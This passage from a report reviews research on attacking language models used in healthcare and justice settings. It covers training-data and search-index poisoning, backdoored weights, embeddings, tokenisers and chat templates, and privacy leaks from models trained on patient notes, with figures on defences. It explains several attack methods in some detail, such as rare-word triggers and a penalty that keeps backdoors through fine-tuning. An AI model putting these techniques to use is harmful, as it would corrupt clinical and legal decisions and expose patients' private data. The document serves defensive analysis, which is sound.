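The rise is modest, but the unchanged benchmark scores are more worrying because a hospital will probably look at them when choosing a model. A competent attacker would also aim to leave them unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance", or how closely the poisoned model matches the original on ordinary inputs, among the standard measures of an attack. Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's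 GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and it scored close to the clean version on sets of medical questions.

### A fixed number of documents

The percentage of training text that is poisoned may be a misleading measure of the attacker's task. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the usual amount of text for each size, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

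Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, less than a sixth of the share in the medical study, though the two attacks did different things.

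A share of 0.001% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data would be about 1,500 documents of the length used here. The same share of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens would be about 70, too few for the attack to work. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and it may even help the attacker because it has more places to plant text.

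The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the step a hospital or court would carry out itself. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, so an agency can't count on many clean examples to dilute a few poisoned ones.

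These results may not generalise. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Teaching a model to do something that requires judgement, such as playing down the risk in reports about a particular defendant, may take more poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers also train a model further to make it helpful and safe before releasing it, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that.

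Whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant may also depend on the trigger. Clean text contains almost nothing that contradicts a rare trigger, whereas a false claim about a vaccine competes with every accurate page on the subject. A fixed amount of misinformation may therefore have less effect as the corpus grows, even if backdoors don't weaken.

An attacker could easily plant 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would make up about 0.27% of a typical training corpus.

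### Planting documents in a search index

Poisoning a search index is quicker than poisoning training data because it takes effect without training. In a system that passes search results to a chatbot, the attacker only needs to add a document to the index and make it rank highly for the targeted question.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on medical question answering in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024). Each planted document repeated a question that the attacker expected, followed by the attacker's own content. The researchers found that the added content moves the document's embedding mostly at right angles to the question's, which hardly affects the match.

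Suppose the question's vector is (3, 4). A document with the same vector has a dot product with the question of 3×3 + 4×4 = 25. The added content shifts the document's vector by (−4, 3), at right angles to the question's vector, to (−1, 7). Its dot product with the question is still −3 + 28 = 25, so it ranks above a genuine answer at (4, 0), which scores 12.

Genuine answers rank below poisoned text in much the same way because they match questions only loosely. In one set of biomedical questions, the best genuine textbook passages had an average dot product of 1.02 with the question, compared with 4.4 for the question with itself.

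Xian and colleagues tested 225 combinations of five question sets, three medical collections, three embedding models and five kinds of planted content, including invented personal details and false diagnoses. An attack succeeded if the planted document came first or second in the search results. The success rate ranged from 58% to 100%, and it was about as high in a collection of 2 million research abstracts as in one of 126,000 textbook passages. On Australian legal questions, it was 78% to 92%.

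The attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, in most cases the planted documents still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time. Public services are exposed to this because their staff ask predictable questions. A probation officer is likely to search for a history of violence or breaches of bail, and a party to the case could write a statement with those searches in mind.

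These figures measure ranking, not whether the chatbot then gave a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues measured wrong answers in 2024, using general questions. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* (2025) reports that, in their tests, five planted texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

Planted documents can also push a genuine one out of the search results. If a search returns five results and planted documents fill all five places, the officer never sees the real record.

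*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed how to do this without guessing the questions. The attack adds vectors to the vector store near the average of the existing ones, a region that is almost empty in real collections. For example, suppose three notes on unrelated subjects have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each has a cosine similarity of 0 with the others, but their average has a similarity of 0.58 with all three. A vector in that position will often rank above genuine notes that match a search only loosely.

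When planted vectors made up about 1% of the database and sat near its overall average, they took roughly 30% of the top-ten search results. Grouping the database by topic and placing vectors near each group's average raised the share to about 80%. The tests did not use medical or court records, and the attack requires the ability to insert vectors. An attacker could do this by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings for others to import. An agency would close that route by computing every vector from its own documents.

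The newest medical test, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the questions. The researchers poisoned an index of medical images with paired text. They made changes to each planted image that a person wouldn't notice but that would make it match many searches, and they changed its text to a plausible but wrong reading. Obvious errors would have failed because a model with good medical knowledge tends to reject them.

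Planted entries made up less than 1% of the index, and performance fell by an average of 8.78% across five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The drop was much larger when the search returned a planted entry. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the MIMIC family, GPT-5 scored 73.2% with a clean index, on a scale where guessing scores 0. It scored 50.0% on the questions for which the search returned a planted entry and 61.3% without any search, so poisoned evidence seems to have been worse than no evidence.

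Retrieved text can also contain instructions, such as an order to ignore a patient's allergies, and the chatbot may follow them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), a guidance article for clinicians, treats this risk as often more pressing for tools that search documents than poisoned training data.

### How well the defences worked

| Study | Defence | Measured result |
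|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Use a language model to delete improbable sentences before training | Removed 80% of the planted text and 20% of the real tweets |
| Schuster and colleagues | The same filter, against planted text reworked to look more natural | Would have to remove 70% of the real tweets to catch 80% of the planted text |
| Alber and colleagues, as Artsi and colleagues report | Check medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts | Caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7% |
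| Souly and colleagues | Continue training on clean text | Slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German |
| Xian and colleagues | Flag documents whose embeddings lie unusually far from trusted ones | Near-perfect detection in almost all tests, and over 95% against another team's attack |
| Yang and colleagues | Filter images and text for outliers, near-duplicates and mismatched pairs | Planted entries reached the results almost as often as before |
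| Yang and colleagues | Ask two medical PhD candidates to spot planted texts | F1 score of 0.087 when 1% of the texts were poisoned |
| Li and colleagues | Adjust the search so that central vectors attract fewer queries | Either cut accuracy substantially or gave little protection |
| Li and colleagues | Detect and remove suspicious vectors | Worked against some ways of planting them and failed against others |

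The sentence filter used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a current model would probably measure fluency better. The loss of real text may be harder to fix, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and a filter that favours fluent sentences could discard much of their text.

The knowledge graph did well, but its two scores imply that about one in five of its alarms was false. It also depends on a collection of established facts. Medicine has one for matters such as which drugs treat which diseases, but courts have none for matters such as whether a particular man broke his curfew. This defence would therefore not work for most of what a case file contains.

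The detector that Xian and colleagues built has the best results in the table. It starts from a set of trusted documents and measures how far a new document's vector x lies from their average μ:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ describes how widely the trusted vectors spread in each direction. A move adds more to the formula's result in directions where trusted vectors vary less. For example, if they typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a move of 5 adds (5/10)² = 0.25 in the first direction and (5/1)² = 25 in the second. Planted documents stand out because their extra content moves their vectors in directions where trusted vectors hardly vary.

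The researchers set the alarm so that about 5% of the trusted documents trigger it. If ordinary documents triggered it at the same rate, a collection of 300,000 would produce about 15,000 false alarms, and someone would have to read those documents. The method also needs trusted documents that cover the searches it protects, which a court may not have for a new kind of case.

Reading the flagged documents might not show whether they are poisoned either. The medical PhD candidates did very badly, even though they knew more medicine than most of the staff who maintain a hospital's search index. The guidance article for clinicians recommends checking where retrieved content came from. For a court or hospital, that could mean recording who submitted each document and searching outsiders' statements separately from official records. This would have limited a hostile party in most of the experiments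 above, but it would not protect against an insider or against poisoned text used to train the model before the court or hospital downloaded it.

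## Experiments that tamper with a model before it is downloaded

To poison a corpus, an attacker has to get text past whoever collects it, wait for somebody else to train on it, and accept that the vectors may not move far enough. Weight poisoning avoids these problems because the attacker edits a finished model, tests the result and uploads the file. Cleaning the training corpus doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't changed it, and every organisation that downloads the file gets the same fault.

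Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, suggest that an attacker could get people to download such a file by posing as a mirror site for a well-known model or by offering a version specialised for one field. The second method would suit an attack on hospitals or courts, which have good reason to want a model that handles their vocabulary.

### Changing one word's vector

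Like word2vec, BERT starts with a look-up table of vectors, but some rows stand for pieces of words, and later layers adjust the vectors to fit the sentence. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT by replacing one row of this table, 768 of the model's roughly 110 million numbers.

A toy classifier shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose it gives each word a score, averages the scores and labels a review negative if the average is below zero. A review of four words that each score −1 has an average of −1, so it is labelled negative. If the attacker adds a trigger word with a score of 10, the average becomes (−4 + 10) / 5 = 1.2, and the review is labelled positive. BERT's calculation is far more complicated, but one well-chosen vector can still outweigh the rest of the text.

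To find that vector, the researchers inserted the trigger into many sentences, measured how far the model was from giving the label they wanted, and adjusted only the trigger's row. Earlier attacks retrained the whole model and needed text similar to the user's. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a trigger that forces the label on any text will also force it on the user's text, so 20,000 samples from Wikipedia were enough. Keeping its notes confidential therefore does not protect a hospital from this attack.

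The table gives the results of this version. The success rate is the share of texts from other classes that the trigger moved into the attacker's class.

| Task | Accuracy before tampering | Accuracy after tampering | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 93.58% | 93.57% | 98.61% |
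| Sentiment of product reviews | 97.03% | 97.00% | 99.94% |
| Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 91.56% | 91.56% | 100% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 91.41% | 91.38% | 100% |

The untampered models assigned at most 9% of such texts to the attacker's class when the word was inserted. Retraining the whole model on the Wikipedia samples cut accuracy on full film reviews to 50%, no better than guessing. A user would notice that drop at once, but not a loss of 0.01 points.

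In some tests, the attack worked less well on longer text. When the researchers prepared the vector on short sentences and used it on much longer product reviews, the success rate fell to 73%. They also inserted one trigger per 100 words of input. At that rate, an attacker would need 40 copies in a 4,000-word witness statement, which a careful reader might question.

Models newer than BERT's generation also have this weakness. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that one altered vector can disrupt a large reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

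### Why a rare word works as a trigger

A row of the look-up table affects the output only when its word appears in the text. If a test set never contains the word whose row was changed, the tampered model gives the same output as the original on that set, so measuring accuracy there cannot detect the tampering.

Using a rare trigger word also protects the backdoor from the user's own training. Fine-tuning changes each number according to how much it contributed to errors on the training examples, so the row for a word that doesn't occur in those examples stays almost as the attacker left it. A clinical team that fine-tunes on a few hundred notes will leave the rows for most rare words almost unchanged. Kurita and colleagues explain that a common word would make a poor trigger because fine-tuning would overwrite its vector and ordinary documents would set off the backdoor by accident.

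Court and hospital files are full of rare words, including surnames, case references and brand names of drugs. Kurita and colleagues tested similar words by making the names of five technology companies triggers for positive sentiment. The model classified every negative sentence containing one of these names as positive, and its accuracy on clean sentences was 92%. A publisher could presumably make a defendant's surname a trigger in the same way, although the researchers tested only company names.

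Both teams propose a simple check that exploits the same property. The user inserts each rare word in the vocabulary into a small set of clean sentences and looks for any word that makes the model put nearly all of them in one class. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and 100 test sentences, this takes about three million classifications, which one graphics card can finish in hours. When Kurita and colleagues tried a version of the check, the triggers stood out clearly in two of their three tasks. The check would miss a trigger made of several words, and more elaborate scanners also have limits.

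### Surviving the user's fine-tuning

In the table above, the user runs the tampered classifier without modifying it. More often, the user fine-tunes a general model, which might erase the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to survive fine-tuning.

Let L be a measure of how badly the backdoor works, so that the attacker wants it low. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest as the weights change, and let h be the gradient of the error on the user's task. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance η against h, which changes L by about

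−η × (g · h)

Suppose g is (1, 2), h is (2, −3) and η is 0.1. The dot product is 2 − 6 = −4, so the step raises L by 0.4 and the backdoor gets weaker. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty to their own training whenever g · h was negative, which steered it towards weights whose backdoor the user's training would weaken only a little. They didn't know the user's data, so they estimated h from a public dataset for a similar task. They also started each trigger with the average vector of ten words that go with the wanted class, such as "great" for positive reviews, in place of its original vector.

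They tested the combined method on BERT with three tasks. After fine-tuning, the trigger flipped 100% of negative sentences in the sentiment task, even when the attacker had only reviews from other datasets. Accuracy was 92.2% to 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The trigger also flipped 96.7% or 100% of toxic comments, depending on the dataset the attacker had used. A simpler attack without the penalty or the head start did worse in some of these tests, flipping only 14.5% of negative sentences in one sentiment test and lowering accuracy to 83.1%.

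Spam detection was much harder to attack. With full knowledge of the user's data, the attack flipped the classification of 57.8% of spam emails and left the F1 score almost unchanged at 98.8. With a substitute dataset it flipped 60.5%, but F1 fell to 68.8, which would have exposed the attack. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains many strong signals, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes, which a few inserted words can't outweigh. A discharge summary that describes the same illness in every paragraph may be hard to attack for the same reason, whereas a two-line nursing entry would not be.

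The flip rate also depended on the user's training settings. When the researchers fine-tuned the sentiment model with a higher learning rate (larger steps) and smaller batches of examples, the rate fell to between 50% and 63%. The same settings reduced a clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. In the toxicity test, the flip rate was still at least 81.7%. A hospital could easily adopt such settings, but they would not remove the backdoor.

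A year later, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with their single altered row. After the user's fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on 98% to 100% of texts, and the model's accuracy was within a percentage point of a clean model's. But they had prepared the row on sentiment data, and they did not test the Wikipedia version this way. The best evidence that a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore comes from tests in which the attacker had guessed the user's task.

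### Evidence from clinical text

Neither of those studies used medical or legal documents, but Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) used hospital notes in *BadCLM*. They took four BERT-type models, three of them pre-trained on biomedical or clinical text, and trained them on MIMIC-III notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Some of the training notes had a trigger and a false label.

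The trigger produced the wrong prediction about 90% of the time, and the specialised models' medical knowledge did not protect them. The researchers measured ordinary performance by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for BERT and stayed at 0.79 for ClinicalBERT, which had already been trained on MIMIC notes.

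The 90% success rate may overstate the attack's effect. Only 359 of the 3,107 test visits ended in death, so even a clean model may have labelled many dying patients as likely survivors, and those ordinary errors would count as successful attacks. The opposite attack, which made the model predict death for patients who lived, succeeded just as often and is stronger evidence, because a clean model would seldom make that mistake. Lyu and colleagues trained the backdoor into a finished prediction tool, so their work shows what would happen to a hospital that used a tampered tool as supplied, but not whether the backdoor would survive the hospital's own fine-tuning.

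A tampered model can also give wrong answers without any trigger. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited the weights of one layer, 1.1% of the total, to replace correct medical facts with false ones. They tested 1,025 facts, and the models repeated the falsehoods even when they reworded the questions. The models' general command of language did not change. In a further test, editing Llama 3 changed its answers to 36% of questions from the US medical licensing exam. A hospital would find a false maximum dose for paracetamol, for example, only by asking about that drug.

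Some altered models carry a visible trace. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes models fine-tuned on harmful answers to questions about MIMIC-III patients. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on proper answers and 20.4% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. In Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, poisoned fine-tuning produced larger added weights than clean fine-tuning did. Shrinking these weights reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72% of cases, but had less effect on other bad advice. To use the trace, a buyer would also need a clean version for comparison, which a publisher who tampered with the model won't provide.

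None of these experiments used court or probation files. The attacks depend on how the models store words, not on the subject of the text, so there is little reason to expect them to fail on legal documents. But the length of those documents and the way they repeat evidence could change the success rates considerably.

### When the user trains for a different task

An attacker who plants a sentiment backdoor in a model can't control what the model is later used for, and a hospital might use it to sort referral letters. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reuse in *The Ripple Effect*. They put sentiment backdoors into four models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5), using well-known names as triggers. Then, acting as the user, they added a new classifier for an unrelated task and trained only that classifier.

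Classifiers built on tampered models tended to assign triggered texts to a single class. In one test, the new task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. A tampered BERT model put 6% of ordinary entries in the "animal" category, but 99.88% of entries that contained the trigger. The tampered model gives all triggered texts similar vectors, away from those of ordinary texts. The new classifier had no training examples in that region, so nearly all triggered texts go to whichever category happens to cover it.

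Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks on a set of medical publications about cancer. They used KL divergence to compare the proportions of labels for triggered and ordinary texts. KL divergence is 0 when the proportions match, and it was 2.79 in the "animal" case. For the cancer publications, it was at least 0.41 in six of the eight combinations of model and attack, and almost 0 in the other two.

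A backdoor meant for somebody else could therefore harm a hospital. If the trigger were a drug company's name, every letter that mentioned the company might go to the same department. *Backdoor Complications (2026)*, from the German security research centre CISPA, reports this kind of effect across three models and 15 datasets, and notes that such a pattern could also reveal the tampering.

That warning sign is unreliable. A rare trigger might never appear in the owner's documents, so the owner would see no odd pattern. Attackers can also suppress the side effects. When Zhang and colleagues did this in the medical test, the highest divergence fell from 2.50 to 0.13, and the sentiment backdoor worked almost as well as before. *Backdoor Complications* reports similar success on tasks the attacker had not seen. Other attackers aim from the start to affect any task, and *MBTSAD* (2025) lists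 one such attack, which plants the backdoor during pre-training.

### Embedding models used for search

Most of this research concerns classifiers. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes backdoor research on embedding models as still at an early stage, but several recent studies have tested the models that search tools use. An agency can use such a model exactly as downloaded, and then the backdoor doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.

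*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that planting false documents in a search index succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, but only 22.3% once the chatbot had common instructions such as checking the retrieved text for errors. The researchers then tampered with the embedding model as well, so that the search also returned text that discouraged the chatbot from checking. This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across six language models. The tampered model's performance on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, was within 1% of the original's. The attack still needed malicious text in the index, so controlling who can add documents would have blocked it.

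Such a control would not have stopped the attack in Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), *Backdoor in the Loop*, in which the attacker supplied only the embedding model and did not alter the document collection. The target was a system in which a language model searches repeatedly, using each set of results to decide what to look for next. When the question contained the trigger, the search returned irrelevant passages instead of useful ones.

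The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge test sets. On questions without the trigger, tampering changed the F1 score of the answers by at most 1.92 points in either direction. The trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points, in one case from 54.0 to 25.6. Another version of the attack kept one chosen document in the results across different searches. In a probation service, that document could be an allegation that a court dismissed long ago.

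Two of the three triggers were ordinary English words, contrary to the rare-word rule. The good scores come from questions without the triggers, so a tester whose questions happened to include one of these words would probably have seen the drop in scores. Testing a search tool on a large sample of real staff questions is therefore more useful than relying on the publisher's benchmark scores, though it won't expose a rare trigger.

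Tampering with other parts of a search system can also threaten confidentiality. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoor in the model that writes the answers. When a question contains the backdoor's trigger, the model reveals the retrieved documents in encoded form.

### Malicious code and malicious behaviour

Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs as soon as software loads the file. A malicious pickle file can steal data before the model processes any documents, and security researchers have found such files on public model sites. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their labels, so loading these files doesn't run hidden code.

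A safer file format does not prevent tampering with a model's numbers. The row that Yang and colleagues altered consists of 768 ordinary numbers, which would load from a safetensors file without any warning. A supplier who says that its models are "in a safe format" has addressed only the risk of malicious code.

An attacker can also leave the weights untouched and tamper with another part of the download. A tokeniser splits text into words or pieces of words and gives each one the number of its row in the look-up table. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) changed the tokeniser's dictionary so that chosen names reached the model as other words. They tested this on named entity recognition (NER), using Reuters news articles and three names.

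| Model | Chosen names missed | F1 before tampering | F1 after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 89.05 | 88.82 |
| GPT-2 | 100% | 92.22 | 92.09 |
| ALBERT | 100% | 90.14 | 89.90 |

This attack is more worrying for redaction than the poisoned tweets in which Schuster and colleagues hid company names, because none of the chosen names reached the name finder and the attacker didn't have to train a model. The three names were those of two organisations and a sports tournament, so the experiment didn't directly test people's surnames. But the model never receives the original word for any kind of name. A redaction tool that also searches the raw text for known names would still catch the name, since that search doesn't use the tokeniser.

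Chatbots have another such component, the chat template, which arranges the user's message and the system's instructions before they reach the model. *BadTemplate* (2026) places a backdoor there, again without changing the weights or any training data.

Kurita and colleagues recommend the standard precaution of comparing each downloaded file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the original publisher lists. Altering the file changes its checksum. An agency has to check the tokeniser and template files as well as the weights, because the weights would pass this check in all of Huang and colleagues' attacks. The comparison detects tampering with a copy, but not tampering by the original publisher, because the listed checksums would match the altered files.

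## Experiments on models trained on patient and court records

If a hospital trains a model on its own notes and publishes it, anyone who downloads it can search it for facts about the patients, even if no one has tampered with it. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker would find. One team recovered names from simple word vectors in 2020, another largely failed to recover diagnoses from BERT in 2021, and a third recovered HIV and abortion histories from a larger model in 2026. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the attacker knew at the start.

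### Names left in a word list

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (*Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, 2020) tested what a hospital reveals when it publishes static embeddings trained on de-identified notes. They used 400,000 consultation notes, which specialists write to a patient's family doctor, from ICES, a health research institute in Toronto. ICES doesn't show researchers real names, so it had already replaced them with invented ones. The researchers treated the invented names as real and deleted 99% of them, to imitate good de-identification software that still misses a few. This left 1,054 separate name words from 650 full names.

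The experiments used 88 models trained with GloVe, skip-gram or CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts the middle word from its neighbours. The attacker picks out the words in a model's word list that look like names. The list doesn't show which first name belongs with which surname, so the attacker measures the distance between the vectors of every pair of names and keeps the 600 closest pairs. Choosing 600 at random from the more than 170,000 possible pairs would have found only a handful of true names.

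| Words counted on each side | Skip-gram: true names among 600 pairs | CBOW | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 (8.5%) | 17 (2.8%) | 8 (1.3%) |
| 5 | 393 (65.6%) | 323 (53.8%) | 278 (46.3%) |
| 9 | 411 (68.5%) | 340 (56.7%) | 323 (53.8%) |

A wider window probably helps because a first name and the surname after it share nearly all their neighbours when the method counts nine words on each side, but almost none when it counts one.

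Linking names to illnesses was much harder. The researchers averaged the vectors of the words in each patient's name and measured the distance from the result to each diagnosis. They mostly used city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. With all three methods, names lay farther from their own patients' diagnoses than from other diagnoses, the opposite of what the theory of word counts predicts. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that names cluster tightly and seldom appear within a few words of a diagnosis, and that the many other names may pull common diagnoses towards the cluster.

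Word frequency could also explain part of the gap between each patient's result and the random groups of diagnoses the researchers tested it against. A patient's own diagnoses tend to be more common than diagnoses picked at random from a list. The length of a word's vector depends partly on how often the word occurs, and city-block distance is sensitive to length.

Although the pattern is the reverse of what one would expect, an attacker can still use it by guessing the diagnoses farthest from a name. The researchers simulated this attack 1,000 times for each model, with 30 randomly chosen diagnoses each time. At best, the top guess was right 8% of the time, and the top five guesses included the right answer 15% of the time. Five random picks from the 30 would include any given diagnosis 17% of the time. This comparison is rough because a patient may have several of the 30 diagnoses or none,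 but it shows that the attack was weak.

Abdalla and colleagues estimate that an attacker could link a full name to a diagnosis for 0.02% to 0.15% of patients, or 20 to 150 people in a hospital with 100,000 patients. They estimate that an attacker could piece together the full names of up to 0.6% of patients.

### Replacing names instead of deleting them

Deleting names makes patients easier to identify than replacing them with random names, because every name that remains after deletion is real. Suppose a clinic's notes name 10,000 patients and its software misses 1% of them. If the clinic deletes the names the software finds, the 100 that remain all belong to patients. If it replaces them with random names, the notes still contain about 10,000 names, and an attacker who picks one has about a 1% chance of picking a real patient, so the clinic can plausibly deny that any particular name is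 genuine.

Abdalla and colleagues recommend replacing real names with invented ones for this reason, but they did not run their attack on notes protected this way. They also warn that the protection would fail if an attacker could tell the invented names from the real ones. For example, if the software draws replacements from a list of common surnames, a real surname it missed would stand out if it isn't on the list, so people with rare names would remain the most exposed.

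Replacing names with invented ones has a further drawback in court records, because an invented name may belong to a real person. A reader who finds that name beside a conviction could believe that person was convicted. A court that replaces names would need to say so prominently in every copy.

### Why BERT gave up so little

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) describes attempts to recover patients' conditions from a contextual model. Lehman, Jain and colleagues put invented names where the real ones had been in the MIMIC-III notes, then trained BERT on the notes. They studied the 27,906 patients whose names appeared at least once. Because only 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's surname, they also trained one model with the patient's name in front of every sentence, and another only on sentences that paired a name with a condition.

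The first experiment measured the probability the model assigned to each condition as the ending of an unfinished sentence containing a patient's name. The resulting rankings were scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the hospital's diagnosis codes, the basic model scored 0.61, while ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the name, would have scored 0.93. On a second list, of conditions extracted from the notes, the model trained only on name-and-condition sentences reached 0.78, below the 0.93 from ranking by frequency.

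A second classifier, trained to predict conditions from BERT's vectors, scored 0.917 when its input included the patient's name and 0.932 when it didn't, so it had evidently learned which conditions were common but nothing useful about individuals. A test of whether a given name was in BERT's training data scored 0.508, against 0.498 for a BERT model that had not been trained on the notes.

With less reassuring results, Lehman and colleagues had each model write 500,000 passages and looked for sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition. The patient did have the condition in 23.5% of these sentences from the model trained on the notes, and in 12.2% of those from ordinary BERT. The model trained on the notes might have memorized details about patients, or it might only have learned which conditions are common in intensive care.

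| | Abdalla and colleagues | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 400,000 consultation notes, chosen because the software could locate a name | 1.2 million intensive-care notes, about 10% of which contained a patient's name |
| What the attacker starts with | The model's word list | The patients' full names |
| Attack | Compare distances between vectors | Complete sentences, train classifiers, compare similarities, generate text |
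| Standard for guessing conditions | Beat a guess of the commonest diagnoses | Beat a ranking of all conditions by frequency |
| Clearest success | Joining first names to surnames | None |

The difference between static and contextual vectors can't fully explain why some models leak more than others. A static table exposes its word list, whereas BERT's vocabulary consists mostly of common words and word pieces fixed before it saw any patient's notes. But Lehman and colleagues also trained word2vec, a static model, on the MIMIC-III notes, and patients' names were closer to their own diagnosis codes by only 0.004 to 0.008 in cosine similarity, with a standard deviation of 0.035 to 0.050. The scarcity of names in MIMIC-III probably matters as well.

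The two teams also counted different things as a leak. Lehman and colleagues looked for patients' names that were closer to those patients' conditions than to other conditions, while Abdalla and colleagues had found them farther away. In BERT, names were also less similar to the patients' own conditions, by an average of 0.037 on the second list (standard deviation 0.015). By the standard of Abdalla and colleagues, that might count as a leak, though common conditions could again explain it.

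The studies hardly conflict on diagnoses, since neither attack could reliably reveal a named patient's condition. The strong result from 2020 was joining names together, which Lehman and colleagues did not try on their word2vec vectors. They also considered only simple attacks, and they advised hospitals to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

In *Anonymisation de documents médicaux en texte libre et en français*, Richard, Talbot and Gimbert trained CamemBERT, a French language model related to BERT, on more than 600,000 documents from Lyon's public hospitals that still contained identifiers. They then masked 1.4 million identifying words in 100,000 texts that the model had not seen and tested whether it could fill them in. It recovered 8% of the words, compared with 0.1% for CamemBERT without the hospital training.

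Most of the recovered words were organisations and towns, which recur throughout one city's records, but some were dates, telephone numbers and names. This attacker has the rest of the document, which helps far more than having only a name. The hospital training also did not improve name-finding. A tool built on the Lyon model had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.946 for one built on ordinary CamemBERT.

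### Finding out whose records a model learned from

An attacker who uses membership inference already has someone's text, such as a discharge letter that a former partner kept, and wants to know whether a particular clinic trained its model on that text.

Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, showed that word2vec embeddings can reveal whether a text was in the training data, even without rare names. They trained word2vec on 10,000 of the Enron emails, after replacing every word that wasn't in a public dictionary. The attack relies on ordinary words that appear together unusually often in the target's text. In their example, "remote" and "work" would be closer together in a model trained on emails from late 2020 than in one trained on older emails.

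To find such pairs, the attacker trains many imitation models, half with the target's emails and half without, and records the distance between each pair of consecutive words. A regression then picks out at most about 50 pairs whose distances best separate the two groups, and the attacker looks up those words in the real model. With larger sets of emails, the attack was right around 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better than chance even with a single email. It also worked when the imitation models were trained on emails from a different company.

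An attacker can test whether a target's text was in the training data without seeing the vectors. Mahloujifar and colleagues built a spam filter on top of word2vec and let the attacker see only its labels. The attacker added chosen words to test emails and watched when the label changed. This method was right 65% of the time with 10 sentences from the target and 79% with 1,000. When the same emails were used to train both the vectors and the filter, accuracy rose to between 77% and 91%. A related attack on a model that predicts the next word was right 71% of the time.

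In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in a model trained on clinical notes rather than emails. They trained a classifier on 8,066 MIMIC-III discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. Classifiers are often more confident about notes they were trained on, so their attack used the classifier's probabilities to infer whether a note was in its training set. The attack reached an AUC of 0.79, although the notes contained no names. They trained it on known members and non-members of the real training set, so this figure is close to a worst case.

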